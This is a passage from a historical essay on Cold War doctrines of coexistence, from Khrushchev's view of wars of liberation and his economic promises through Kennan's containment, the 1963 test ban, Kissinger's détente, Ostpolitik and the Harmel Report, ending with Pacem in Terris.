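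A party that was sure of winning the argument should also have had little reason to jam the other side's broadcasts. Khrushchev had claimed in Foreign Affairs that American visitors could see there was no hope of turning the Soviet people against the party. Soviet leaders seem to have been less certain than he was. They stopped jamming the Voice of America in June 1963, began again as their troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, stopped in September 1973, and began again during the Polish strikes of August 1980. They jammed Radio Liberty throughout. The doctrine allowed jamming at any time, and the leaders appear to have decided when to jam based on how much they feared the news.

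### Arming a liberation movement

The January 1961 speech contains the fullest account of which wars communists could support. Khrushchev sorted wars into three kinds.

| Kind of war | His example | His position |
|---|---|---|
| World war | A nuclear attack by the imperialists on the socialist states | Prevent it |
| Local war between states | The British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt in 1956 | Prevent it, because it could grow into a nuclear war |
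| War of national liberation or popular uprising | Vietnam, Algeria, Cuba | Support it "wholeheartedly and without reservations" |

Khrushchev argued that colonial powers never gave up their colonies freely, so wars of liberation would continue as long as imperialism did. He called the Algerian war against France "a sacred war" and said that the Soviet Union had helped such peoples and would continue to. In his view, this help did not break the rule against war between states, because the Algerians were not a state attacking another. He did not regard it as exporting revolution either, since by his account Moscow only helped people who had already risen. He had told American readers that it was ridiculous to think revolutions were made to order.

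The argument is weak on territory. In 1959 Khrushchev said that coexistence obliged states not to violate each other's territorial integrity "in any form and under any pretext whatsoever". France held that Algeria was legally part of France. To arm the Algerians without breaking his own rule, Khrushchev had to assume that the French claim was void. He took that assumption from Marxist teaching on colonies, which the French government did not accept. Washington and Moscow could fully agree on the principle of non-interference and still disagree about almost every war to which it might apply.

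Supporting these wars was also more dangerous than his classification suggests. Khrushchev explained that the Americans had not openly joined the French war in Vietnam because they knew China and the Soviet Union would give the other side the same kind of help, and the fighting could then grow into a world war. The fear of nuclear war that ruled out war between states was thus also supposed to keep the Americans out of wars of liberation. This worked only as long as the Americans feared a wider war more than the Soviets did. In 1965 they sent their own troops to fight in Vietnam, and Soviet leaders had to decide how much help they could give without starting the world war that Khrushchev had promised to prevent.

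### Overtaking America

The formula depended on socialism winning the contest. If socialism was going to win, each year of peace brought victory closer, and a treaty that preserved the peace was not a defeat. Khrushchev told the party staff that the most important thing was to gain time in the economic competition. He expected even the most stubborn sceptics abroad to choose socialism once the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States.

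He cited economists' estimates that the Soviet Union would pass the United States in total output by 1965 and in output per person around 1970. Soviet industry, he said, had produced less than 30 percent as much as American industry in 1950 and now produced about 60 percent as much. By his figures, Soviet industry had recently been growing at 10.9 percent a year and American industry at 2.3 percent. Extending those rates gives a similar answer.

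The Programme turned these forecasts into public promises. According to *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on the text at a sanatorium outside Moscow. Khrushchev then dictated 46 pages of revisions. He warned the drafters against promises the party could not keep, but insisted on the claim that the country would overtake the United States in output per person by 1970. Soviet citizens would also be eating more meat and dairy produce by then than Americans ate in 1961. By 1980 the housing shortage would be over and the country would have built communism "in the main". Nearly 44 million people attended meetings to discuss the draft.

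The plan behind the Programme set even more exact figures. Fokin and his colleagues report that the planners wanted annual meat consumption to rise from about 32 kilograms a person in 1958 to 85 kilograms by 1975, and fruit from 10 kilograms to 106 by 1980. Shoppers could check these targets, which made them both persuasive and risky. Khrushchev seems to have understood that people would judge the system by what they had to eat. His son later recalled that Khrushchev rejected a "trouserless communism" in which everyone was equal and nobody had enough.

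American analysts thought the comparison overstated Soviet output. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* put Soviet industrial output at the end of 1960 at about 42 percent of the American level, not 60. Even if Soviet industry grew exactly as planned, by 1970 it would only reach the American level of 1960. If American industry grew by 4.5 percent a year, a rate the analysts considered, its output would by then be more than 50 percent higher than in 1960. The analysts also noted that Khrushchev was now promising to pass the *present* level of American output within ten years, which is much easier than passing the level American industry would reach by then.

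Khrushchev's successors dropped his targets without announcing it. The new Five Year Plan that Brezhnev and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, published in February 1966 also ran to 1970, so readers could compare the two sets of figures. A newspaper report that March, *New Five Year Plan Rejection of Khrushchev's Over-Ambitious Targets*, concluded that they were quietly abandoning his plan and that nobody mentioned it any more. The Soviet Union later passed the United States in steel production, but Khrushchev had told the party that communism could not be built with machines and metals alone. Meat consumption in 1980 was less than 60 kilograms a person, according to official statistics.

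Yet the Programme remained in force until 1986. Fokin and colleagues argue that the leadership had published a timetable it could not easily revise without admitting failure, and that the welfare targets then limited what later reformers could do. The failure also weakened the case for coexistence. After 1970, a Soviet leader could still say that peace gave socialism time, but he could no longer say how much time it needed. In 1976 Brezhnev spoke of favourable conditions but gave no date for overtaking any other country. At the next congress, in 1981, he listed revolutions in Ethiopia, Afghanistan and Nicaragua among recent victories. Gains in poor countries seem to have partly replaced economic growth as evidence that coexistence helped socialism, and to have made Soviet leaders less willing to give up such gains for better relations with Washington.

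### Czechoslovakia and the Brezhnev Doctrine

Soviet leaders always spoke of peaceful coexistence between states with *different* social systems. Relations among socialist states were supposed to follow a better principle, which the party called socialist internationalism. Khrushchev described it in 1961 as brotherly cooperation among countries that had no insoluble conflicts. In practice, the weaker socialist states had less protection from Moscow than its enemies did.

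Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary during the Suez crisis of 1956. Khrushchev said Western representatives had whispered to him that Moscow had its difficulties in Hungary and they had theirs in Egypt, so neither side should interfere with the other. He was proud of having refused to stay out of Egypt, but he did not say that a rule against interference might also have applied to Hungary.

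George Kennan, the American diplomat who had argued for containment, attacked this blind spot in *Peaceful coexistence* (Kennan, 1960), his reply to Khrushchev's article, and accused the Soviet leaders of insincerity. According to *The Coexistence Debate*, an article in the American magazine The New Leader, he cited "overwhelming historical evidence" that the communist governments of Eastern Europe had not come to power through purely internal upheavals. *The Coexistence Debate* also points out that the Soviet party had admitted some of Stalin's crimes at home but had never admitted any departure from peaceful coexistence abroad. Publicly renouncing Stalin's expansion would have done much to make Khrushchev's formula believable, but it would also have called into question the governments of half a dozen allies, and it is hard to imagine the party letting him do that.

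In 1968 the Czechoslovak communist leader Alexander Dubček relaxed censorship and began other reforms. He kept his country in the Soviet alliance and said he was improving socialism. On the night of 20 August, the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria sent in their armies. Sergei Kovalev set out the Soviet justification in Pravda in September. He argued that each communist party was responsible to the other socialist countries as well as to its own people, and that nobody could set one country's sovereignty against the interests of world socialism. He said critics who called the invasion illegal were forgetting that no law stood above class in a world divided into classes. In November Brezhnev told the Polish party congress that a threat to socialism in one country was the common concern of all socialist countries. Western writers called this the Brezhnev Doctrine, a name Soviet officials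 rejected.

Seven years earlier, Khrushchev had announced that a return to capitalism was no longer socially or economically possible in any country of the socialist camp. If he was right, the invasion was not needed to prevent one, and Soviet leaders did not explain what had changed.

The invasion was still consistent with the formula in one respect. Class struggle took priority everywhere, and Soviet leaders held back from pursuing it by force against the West because a war there might have killed everybody. Czechoslovakia had no nuclear weapons and no ally prepared to use them, so invading it carried no such risk. An adversary that relied on the formula for its safety was therefore relying mostly on its own ability to retaliate. The 1977 constitution still treated relations with other socialist states separately, in Article 30, which refers to comradely mutual assistance.

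### Licence for aggression or cover for retreat

Many American officials took the formula as a licence for aggression. In the CIA's *Comments on Khrushchev's Article in Foreign Affairs* (1959), an official told the agency's director that the article was an almost classic example of a "double track" approach, meaning that Khrushchev had presented the Soviet state's policy and entirely ignored the communist movement's subversion. *The International Aims and Policies of the Soviet Union*, a scholarly article on Khrushchev's strategy, treats the phrase "peaceful coexistence" as effective propaganda that hid his real goals.

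The January 1961 speech was their best evidence. Kennedy took office two weeks after Khrushchev gave it, and he told his senior officials to study it. In it, Khrushchev called liberation wars sacred and said the Soviet Union would sign a treaty with East Germany and end the Western occupation of West Berlin, which he called a thorn in the heart of Europe. The following year he put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Time's *The Khrushchev Code* found further proof in the Programme, where the party had kept room for "all forms of struggle, peaceful and non-peaceful". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase concerns how workers might take power in their own countries. It shows that the party had not given up violent revolution, which it never claimed to have done, but it isn't evidence of whether the party would attack the West.

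Other observers thought that Khrushchev had given up spreading revolution by war and kept the militant language so that his party and the Chinese would accept the change. The same speech supports this view rather well. He was reporting on a meeting of 81 parties at which the Chinese had challenged his approach, so he had good reason to sound militant about colonies. But he also spoke at length about the effects of nuclear weapons. He said that one hydrogen bomb on an industrial area could kill 1.5 million people at once, that four could kill 20 million in Britain, and that the United States might lose between 50 and 75 million people in a day. He probably would not have dwelt on such numbers if he had wanted to prepare his party to take risks.

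Soviet conduct under Khrushchev also fell well short of his words. China recognised the Algerian rebels' provisional government within days of its creation in September 1958. The Soviet Union gave it full legal recognition only in March 1962, when France had agreed to a ceasefire and offending Paris carried little risk. Khrushchev also withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Brezhnev, too, put relations with Washington first when he had to choose. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies for an ally in what Moscow considered a war of liberation. Less than three weeks later, Brezhnev signed SALT I with him in Moscow.

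The evidence that peaceful coexistence was a retreat is stronger where nuclear war seemed close, while the evidence that it was a licence for struggle elsewhere is stronger where Soviet leaders thought the Americans would not fight, as in Angola in the 1970s. Neither group of observers could have predicted this pattern from the doctrine, which set out what Soviet officials were allowed to do but left them to judge the risk. To predict Moscow's next step, a Western government had to estimate how dangerous that step looked to Soviet leaders.

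The language still had effects of its own. Khrushchev needed the word "sacred" to show his party and the Chinese that he had not deserted the revolution, but Americans read it too. Kennedy responded to the speech by expanding the forces trained to fight guerrillas, and he sent some of them to Vietnam.

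## Containment and the expectation that the Soviet system would change

Before Khrushchev, American officials already had their own theory of how a peaceful contest would end. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, Kennan (1947) predicted that Soviet power would break up or grow milder if the United States blocked its expansion for long enough. He signed the article "X" because he ran the State Department's planning staff. Reporters soon identified him, and readers took the article for official policy.

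Some Americans at the time, such as the former vice president Henry Wallace, wanted to win back Soviet trust through concessions. Others talked of attacking while only the United States had the atomic bomb. Kennan argued that concessions would not work and that war was unnecessary. American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, an encyclopedia article, describes containment as promising an eventual American victory and freedom for Eastern Europe without preventive war.

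### Kennan's argument

Kennan argued that Soviet hostility came partly from Marxism, which taught the Soviet leaders that the capitalist world was their enemy and that they had a duty to help overthrow it. They also needed an enemy to justify how they ruled. The party could blame the dictatorship on capitalists in Russia until it announced that they were gone. After that, it needed a foreign threat, and millions of people now worked in the police and other bodies that would be unnecessary without one. American concessions could not remove this hostility, because American actions had not caused most of it.

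But Kennan thought that Soviet leaders, though hostile, were in no hurry, because they believed that history would destroy capitalism. They therefore had no right to gamble with what the revolution had already won. He compared them to the Church and contrasted them with Napoleon and Hitler. They would press wherever they could and retreat without panic where they met superior force, so the United States could hold them back without a war, by "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment". He warned against threats and bluster, which might leave Soviet leaders unable to yield without humiliation.

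Kennan then considered how ten or fifteen years of containment would affect the Soviet Union. Forced industrialisation and war had exhausted its people, and it was building heavy industry without a proper road network. It had no settled way to replace Stalin, who had taken 12 years to consolidate his own succession to Lenin, during which millions of people had died as a result. The party tolerated no other organisation, so if it split, nothing else would hold the country together. Americans could add to the strain by governing themselves well and avoiding the depression that Moscow expected. Kennan concluded that no "mystical, Messianic movement" could face frustration for ever without adjusting to it. The outcome would be "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

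Kennan turned Marx's prophecy against the Soviet Union, which in his account bore "the seeds of its own decay". He admitted that he could not prove this, and his argument is weakest at its last step, where he predicted that waiting would wear down leaders he had described as able to wait indefinitely. The two claims are consistent only if Soviet patience depended on signs of Western decline, in which case a prosperous West would undermine it. Kennan came close to saying this when he called capitalist decrepitude the keystone of communist philosophy. But he did not explain why rulers who needed a foreign enemy would respond to disappointment by mellowing instead of becoming more repressive.

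Kennan also named no shared danger, and the article does not mention atomic weapons. He advised Americans to treat Moscow as "a rival, not a partner". He explained why living beside the Soviet Union was not defeat, but he gave Americans very little reason to sign agreements with it.

### Lippmann's objection and NSC 68

The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the article that autumn in a series of columns, which he republished as *The Cold War*. He called containment a "strategic monstrosity". He argued that meeting Soviet pressure wherever it appeared would let Moscow choose the time and place of every contest and force the Americans to rely on weak client governments around the edges of Europe and Asia. Lippmann also thought it reckless to stake policy on a Soviet decline that might not come. He wanted to negotiate the withdrawal of Soviet, American and British armies from the European continent.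 Kennan had written that Americans could not expect "political intimacy" with the Soviet regime. Lippmann replied that rival powers had always reached settlements without it, and that arranging them was the job of diplomats.

Kennan came to agree with much of this. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he had meant mainly economic and political pressure, and he regretted not specifying geographical limits more clearly. Still, Lippmann had read him fairly. Kennan had called for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached, and in March 1947 President Truman had promised to support free peoples against subjugation without specifying the limits of that promise.

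The government then moved further in the direction Lippmann feared. In April 1950, after the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as head of the planning staff, argued for a vast military build-up. He made the case in a top-secret report to the president, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (Nitze, 1950). Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the report's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government.

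In the report, better known as the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, Nitze kept Kennan's aim of "a fundamental change in the nature of the Soviet system", and his view that frustrating Soviet plans was the first step towards it. But he was much less confident than Kennan that there was time for this. He expected the Soviet Union to have enough atomic bombs by 1954 to do the United States terrible damage in a surprise attack, and he wrote that without superior military strength containment was "no more than a policy of bluff".

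Strength therefore had to come before serious negotiation. Nitze treated talks mainly as a way to win public support for rearmament and to record the gains it brought. The National Security Council paper lists a "false sense of security" from "a deceptive change in Soviet tactics" among the dangers. The warning was reasonable, but an official who accepted it could dismiss any Soviet concession, because a sincere change and a deceptive one look alike at first. Truman approved the programme after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American military spending roughly tripled.

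### Liberation, Solarium and Hungary

Other critics thought containment too soft. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who had become a fierce anti-communist, argued in *Containment or Liberation?* (1953) that even perfect containment would let the communists keep everything they already held. He expected them to use the years of quiet to consolidate their rule across Europe and Asia, after which they would be too strong to contain. Unlike Kennan, he thought time favoured Moscow. Republicans added a moral objection in their 1952 election platform, calling containment "negative, futile and immoral" because it abandoned "countless human beings" to despotism.

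John Foster Dulles, who drafted that part of the platform, became President Eisenhower's secretary of state in January 1953 and had to turn the promise of liberation into policy. He told the senators considering his appointment that liberation did not mean a war of liberation. Over the next few years he developed the idea, later known as peaceful evolution, that outside pressure, Western example and people's own wish for a better life would change communist systems from within. In 1957 he described communist rule in China as a passing phase, and Chinese leaders came to regard such remarks as a plan of attack.

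In the summer of 1953, Eisenhower had three teams of officials and officers argue for rival strategies toward the Soviet Union, in an exercise named Solarium after a room in the White House. Kennan led the team for continued containment. The second team proposed drawing a line around the communist bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it. The third wanted to break up the bloc through covert action, propaganda and economic pressure, and accepted a higher risk of war. After the teams reported, Eisenhower remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. The policy he approved in October kept containment and relied more heavily on nuclear retaliation. It included the finding that the United States could not detach a major Eastern European country from the Soviet bloc except by war or with Soviet consent.

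Three years later Hungarians rose against their communist government and for a few days seemed to have won. Some expected Western help, partly because of broadcasts by the American-funded Radio Free Europe. But on 27 October 1956 Dulles said publicly that the United States did not see Eastern European countries as potential military allies, a message meant to reassure Moscow. Soviet troops began crushing the uprising on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled. Eisenhower protested and admitted refugees, but he sent no troops, because he feared that Soviet leaders who were losing their grip on Eastern Europe might risk a world war.

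Burnham was right that containment abandoned the captive peoples, but the advocates of liberation abandoned them too, after encouraging some of them to fight. Liberation depended on a government willing to risk nuclear war for Hungary, and Eisenhower had decided against taking that risk before the Hungarians revolted.

### "Safe for diversity"

Kennedy's *American University Commencement Address* (1963) made the shared danger central to the argument. Speaking in Washington on 10 June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere.

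He said Americans found communism "profoundly repugnant as a negation of personal freedom and dignity", and later called the communist drive to impose its system on others "the primary cause of world tension today". Between these two statements he praised Russian achievements in science and space, and recalled that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War. He could condemn communism and still praise Russians because he distinguished a people from its government, saying that no system was so evil that its people must lack virtue.

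Kennedy argued for cooperation partly on military grounds. In a total war, the two strongest powers would be the main targets, and all they had built "would be destroyed in the first 24 hours". He also appealed to what all people share, including one small planet, the same air, concern for their children's futures and the fact that "we are all mortal". That passage made the speech famous, but the military facts are a stronger argument for cooperation. People have always been mortal and have always fought wars, but it was new that neither power could destroy the other and survive.

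He used this to answer those who believed that communists never kept their word. Even the most hostile nations, he said, could be relied upon to keep treaties that were in their own interest, and only those. He was asking Americans to trust Moscow's wish to survive, not its honesty. He also repeated Kennan's advice about humiliation, now with more at stake, warning that nuclear powers must never force an adversary to choose either "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war".

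In 1917 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to enter the First World War because the world must be made "safe for democracy". Kennedy, who had mentioned Wilson twice in his opening remarks, said that if the two sides could not yet end their differences, they could "help make the world safe for diversity". By changing Wilson's last word, he conceded that peace did not require every country to be a democracy and that the communist states might survive. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, calls this a bold statement for 1963, when Moscow had crushed liberty in Eastern Europe.

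Kennedy limited the concession. He wanted each nation to choose its own future as long as it did not interfere with the choices of others, and by that test Hungary had not chosen its own future. He also said he hoped that "constructive changes within the Communist bloc" would bring new solutions within reach. He no longer required the Soviet system to change before the two sides could agree, but he still expected agreements to become easier if it did.

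### How the test ban passed the Senate

Kennedy was more guarded when he asked the Senate to approve a treaty. His *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 8 August (Kennedy, 1963) listed ten considerations, five of which were assurances about what the treaty would not change. He said that it came with no secret understandings, that the United States could withdraw on three months' notice, and that no unrecognised government would gain recognition by signing. American nuclear progress would continue, and the country would still need military strength.

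He mentioned fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, but his main argument was that the treaty made the United States safer. He said that tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance, while unlimited testing would let other countries develop weapons more cheaply and quickly than they could underground. He also appealed to the authority of both parties, noting that Eisenhower had proposed such a treaty in 1959 and that Republicans and Democrats had both endorsed its principles in their 1960 platforms.

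The Joint Chiefs of Staff examined the treaty separately. According to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), in June they had rejected a comprehensive ban unless it allowed small tests and provided for on-site inspection. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a secret paper of 12 August, lists four conditions for accepting the limited ban.

| Condition | What the Chiefs concluded |
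|---|---|
| The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important technical lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty | Not fully met. The probable Soviet lead in very large bombs would last, while Soviet scientists could catch up in small weapons by testing underground |
| Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance | Met, if the United States kept adequate safeguards |
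| The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay | Met, with 90 days' notice |
| If the treaty falls short on technology or cheating, it must bring advantages elsewhere | Met. It might divide the Soviet Union from China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension |

The Chiefs judged that the treaty would bring a modest technical loss, but wrote that the political gain of a "further division of our enemy" would compensate for it. Khrushchev had similarly told his party staff in 1961 that disarmament was an active fight against imperialism. Officials in both capitals could therefore recommend the same treaty to sceptics as a way of weakening the other side.

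The Chiefs asked for four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that would keep their scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and better means of detecting violations. But their most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. This put Kennedy in a difficult position, because speaking more warmly of peace increased that fear.

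The Senate leaders of the two parties, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that Kennedy restate his policy in writing. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", including all four of the Chiefs' safeguards. He added that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, a point Eisenhower had raised, and that the United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty. Three months after speaking of common mortality, he promised forces able to destroy any aggressor "even after absorbing a first strike".

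Most Americans already favoured a test ban. Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, reported in July that 47 percent supported a ban without conditions and 26 percent with them, while 17 percent opposed it. Nearly all the opponents said that Russia would break the agreement. In August, Gallup found 61 percent for Senate approval of the signed treaty and 18 percent against, according to *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a collection of polls compiled by a campaign group, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Some of this support was shallow. Terchek (1970), in *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty*, cites a survey in which 47.3 percent of women and 21.5 percent of men had no opinion or had not heard of the treaty.

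Kennedy's speech probably did not create this majority. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 surveys and found that about two thirds of Americans had supported a test ban with the Soviet Union since the mid-1950s, although most of them opposed stopping American tests alone. In November 1963, after the treaty had taken effect, 73 percent said that Soviet agreement to it did not mean Russia had become more peaceful. Most voters seem to have accepted a treaty with an enemy as long as it bound the enemy too. The safeguards were mostly meant for the senators and the Chiefs, who needed more persuading.

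Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opened the debate on the test ban treaty on 9 September by calling it "both safe and wise", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. He could cite hearings in which all but one of the witnesses believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, according to the debate text, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). Richard Russell and John Stennis, two southern Democrats with influence on military affairs, opposed the treaty. Barry Goldwater wanted to delay it until Soviet forces had left Cuba. The Senate rejected this and other proposed reservations before approving the treaty, according to *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), in the scientists' newsletter FAS. The 80 votes in favour came from 55 Democrats and 25 Republicans.

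### Two claims about time

By 1963 American and Soviet leaders were both telling their people that a long peace would favour their own side. Khrushchev expected socialism to win by producing more, and had set dates for this. Kennan expected the Soviet system to weaken from within. The ten to fifteen years he had allowed for this ended in 1962 without a break-up, although Khrushchev had emptied most of Stalin's camps and revised the doctrine on war, changes an optimist could see as mellowing. No American party had written Kennan's timetable into its programme, so Kennedy could speak of gradual change without giving a date.

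At most one of the two forecasts could be right, but both supported restraint. Suppose each government estimates the chance, *p*, that its system will prevail if peace lasts, and the chance, *w*, that it will prevail through war. It has reason to keep the peace as long as *p* is greater than *w*. If Washington and Moscow each put their *p* at 0.8, at least one of them is badly mistaken, because the two chances cannot add up to more than 1. Both will still choose peace, because each puts *w* close to zero once the other has hydrogen bombs.

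A government that thinks time is against it might put *p* at only 0.1. In 1947, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, an American with that view might have put *w* at 0.3 and concluded that it was better to fight soon. People who talked of preventive war reasoned roughly this way. By 1963 *w* was so low that even a pessimist had reason to avoid war. Leaders no longer had to believe in victory to think restraint was sensible, but they still needed that belief to explain to their followers why restraint was not surrender.

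The same belief made other kinds of cooperation harder. A Soviet leader who read Kennan or Dulles would learn that the Americans expected to win through changes inside the Soviet Union. He would then have reason to fear foreign visitors, books and broadcasts even when he wanted a treaty. The limited test ban largely avoided this problem because it brought no inspectors onto Soviet soil.

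## Détente and the case for dealing with an adversary without approving of it

Kennedy had asked Americans to accept one treaty with a government they disliked. President Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, wanted a series of agreements with the same government, on missiles, Berlin, trade and science. Soviet tanks had ended the Czechoslovak reforms five months before his inauguration, so he could hardly claim that the Soviet system was mellowing as Kennan had predicted. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger needed reasons for cooperating with the Soviet Union as it was.

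### Kissinger's statement to the Senate

Kissinger gave his fullest account of these reasons to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 19 September 1974. By then he was secretary of state, and Nixon had resigned over Watergate. According to the official note of one drafting session (Blackwill, 1974, *Memorandum of Conversation*), he told his aides to turn the whole statement into a defence of the new administration's policy while building on Nixon's achievements.

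In *Detente With the Soviet Union*, Kissinger began with the danger that two nations could now destroy mankind. He then answered the charge that his policy was indifferent to tyranny. The United States was "not neutral" between freedom and tyranny, he said, but "the preservation of human life and human society are moral values, too". A nuclear war would destroy free institutions, so people who cared about freedom had a moral duty to prevent one.

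This is a good reply to anyone who thinks survival is a merely selfish aim. But it only establishes a duty to avoid nuclear war, which most of Kissinger's critics accepted. They doubted that lower tariffs on Soviet goods helped prevent one.

Kissinger also tried to show that Soviet sincerity was irrelevant. Many senators shared Nitze's old fear that Soviet concessions might be a trick. Kissinger replied that Americans should ask whether peace served their own purposes. He warned that if they based policy on Soviet motives, they would swing between suspicion and euphoria whenever Moscow changed its tone. He conceded that Soviet restraint might be tactical but said, without giving an example, that "a tactical change sufficiently prolonged becomes a lasting transformation".

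Linkage was supposed to prolong the change. Nixon had told his cabinet secretaries in February 1969 that the Soviet Union could not expect cooperation in one place for long while it pursued confrontation in another. Since 1972 the two governments had agreed to work together on cancer, earthquakes, farming and the environment, and their astronauts were training for a joint mission in 1975. They had also negotiated normal tariffs and credits. Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to show more restraint in a crisis if they stood to lose this network of agreements in a confrontation.

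Linkage is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's moral argument. If preventing nuclear war is a duty, an American president cannot sensibly hold back an arms treaty to punish Soviet conduct in Africa. Kissinger flew to Moscow for missile talks in January 1976 even though Soviet weapons and Cuban troops were deciding the civil war in Angola. He soon explained that the United States did not limit arms as a favour to the Soviet Union. That left trade as the main reward he could withhold.

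Yet Kissinger had told the senators that trade could not secure freer emigration, because American credits were "a tiny fraction" of the capital available to Moscow and normal tariffs gave only marginal bargaining power. Rewards too small to change Soviet emigration policy may also have been too small to keep Soviet leaders out of Angola. He could plausibly have answered that they would give up a foreign adventure more readily than control over their own people, but he did not make that argument.

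### Recognising the status quo in order to change it

West German politicians had faced a similar problem since August 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall and neither Bonn nor Washington could stop it. The West German government refused to recognise East Germany and insisted on free elections as the first step to reunification. On 15 July 1963, the day the test ban talks opened in Moscow, West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, and his spokesman, Egon Bahr, proposed a different approach in speeches at a church academy in Tutzing, Bavaria.

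In *Change through Rapprochement*, Bahr (1963) applied Kennedy's recent speech to Germany and drew from it the idea of overcoming the status quo "by not changing the status quo for the time being", which he admitted sounded paradoxical. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would never let the West take East Germany, so any reunification would need Soviet consent. He therefore thought that trying to topple the East German government was futile and that any change would have to come from that government. It had built the Wall out of fear for its survival, and Western pressure increased that fear. If the West stopped threatening it and trade improved people's lives, the government might one day feel safe enough to loosen the border.

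Bahr called the regime's fears "thoroughly justifiable", a startling thing for a West Berlin official to say less than two years after the Wall went up. According to a speech from the German Federal Foreign Office (2017), he later said he hadn't felt brave when he dictated the words "change through rapprochement". He told his audience that cooperation was not surrender because the Western world was better and would prevail peacefully, and Khrushchev had been telling communists much the same about socialism.

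Brandt himself said that day that Germans could solve their problem only with the Soviet Union, never against it, although they could not give up their right to unity (Willy Brandt Biography, *Speech at the Tutzing Academy, 15 July 1963*). As chancellor from October 1969, he turned these ideas into Ostpolitik, his policy towards the East. He signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, and his government signed one with East Germany in 1972.

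The Moscow treaty described Europe's frontiers as inviolable, which ruled out changing them by force but not by agreement. Brandt's government also delivered a letter in Moscow stating that the treaty did not conflict with its aim of German unity through free self-determination. The government could therefore accept the frontier in practice without accepting that Germany should stay divided. The Christian Democratic opposition thought Brandt was giving away German rights for nothing, and in April 1972 it came within two votes of removing him. Some communists also had doubts, including the East German foreign minister, Otto Winzer, who called Bahr's idea "aggression in felt slippers".

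Ostpolitik let many divided families visit and telephone each other more often, which made their lives easier. But greater security did not lead the East German government to relax its control in the way Bahr had hoped. Its secret police grew from about 43,000 full-time staff in 1970 to about 75,000 in 1980, partly to watch the additional visitors. After the Wall opened in November 1989, reunification did need Soviet consent, as Bahr had predicted. But he had expected change to come only from the regime, and crowds in the streets forced it to act. He had also been wrong to dismiss economic trouble as a cause of collapse. IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute that Bahr once directed, credits his policy with laying a foundation for the end of the Cold War. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Ostpolitik made West Germany look less threatening to Moscow, and so made it less risky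 for Gorbachev to let East Germany go.

NATO needed a justification that 15 governments could share. France had left the alliance's military command in 1966. *Harmel Report*, NATO's short history of the episode, says people were questioning whether the alliance should exist at all. According to the Berlin Policy Journal, West Germany also feared that its allies would settle for a détente that left Germany divided. The Belgian foreign minister, Pierre Harmel, proposed a study of the alliance's future, and ministers adopted the resulting report in December 1967.

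In the Harmel Report, NATO gave itself the two functions of deterring attack and seeking a more stable relationship in which governments could settle the underlying disputes. The ministers wrote that "military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary", because states that feel secure are freer to negotiate. They judged that the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence had changed the nature of the confrontation "but not the basic problems". They also wrote that no stable settlement in Europe was possible without a solution to the German question. Macintyre finds in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report* that the West Germans used the exercise to strengthen their own Ostpolitik.

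The report addressed the Joint Chiefs' worry of 1963 that talks would make Western voters unwilling to pay for defence. It made defence a condition of détente, so a government could ask voters for both. This approach was less helpful when the two conflicted. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe and offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

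### Error and the person who errs

The Catholic Church had been stricter about dealing with communists than most Western governments. In 1937 Pope Pius XI called communism intrinsically wrong and forbade anyone who wanted to save Christian civilisation to collaborate with it in any undertaking. In 1949 the Vatican declared that Catholics who professed communist doctrine were excommunicated. On 11 April 1963 Pope John XXIII set out a different approach in an encyclical, or papal letter, called *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"; Vatican, 1963).

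The pope distinguished an error from the person who falls into it, who keeps his human dignity and may yet find the truth. He also distinguished a false philosophy from the political and social movements that grow out of it. The philosophy stays fixed once written down, but the movements have to act in changing conditions and may contain "good and commendable elements". Meetings that had once seemed useless might therefore now achieve something. He said that judging when to hold them required prudence, and he reserved the Church's right to intervene.

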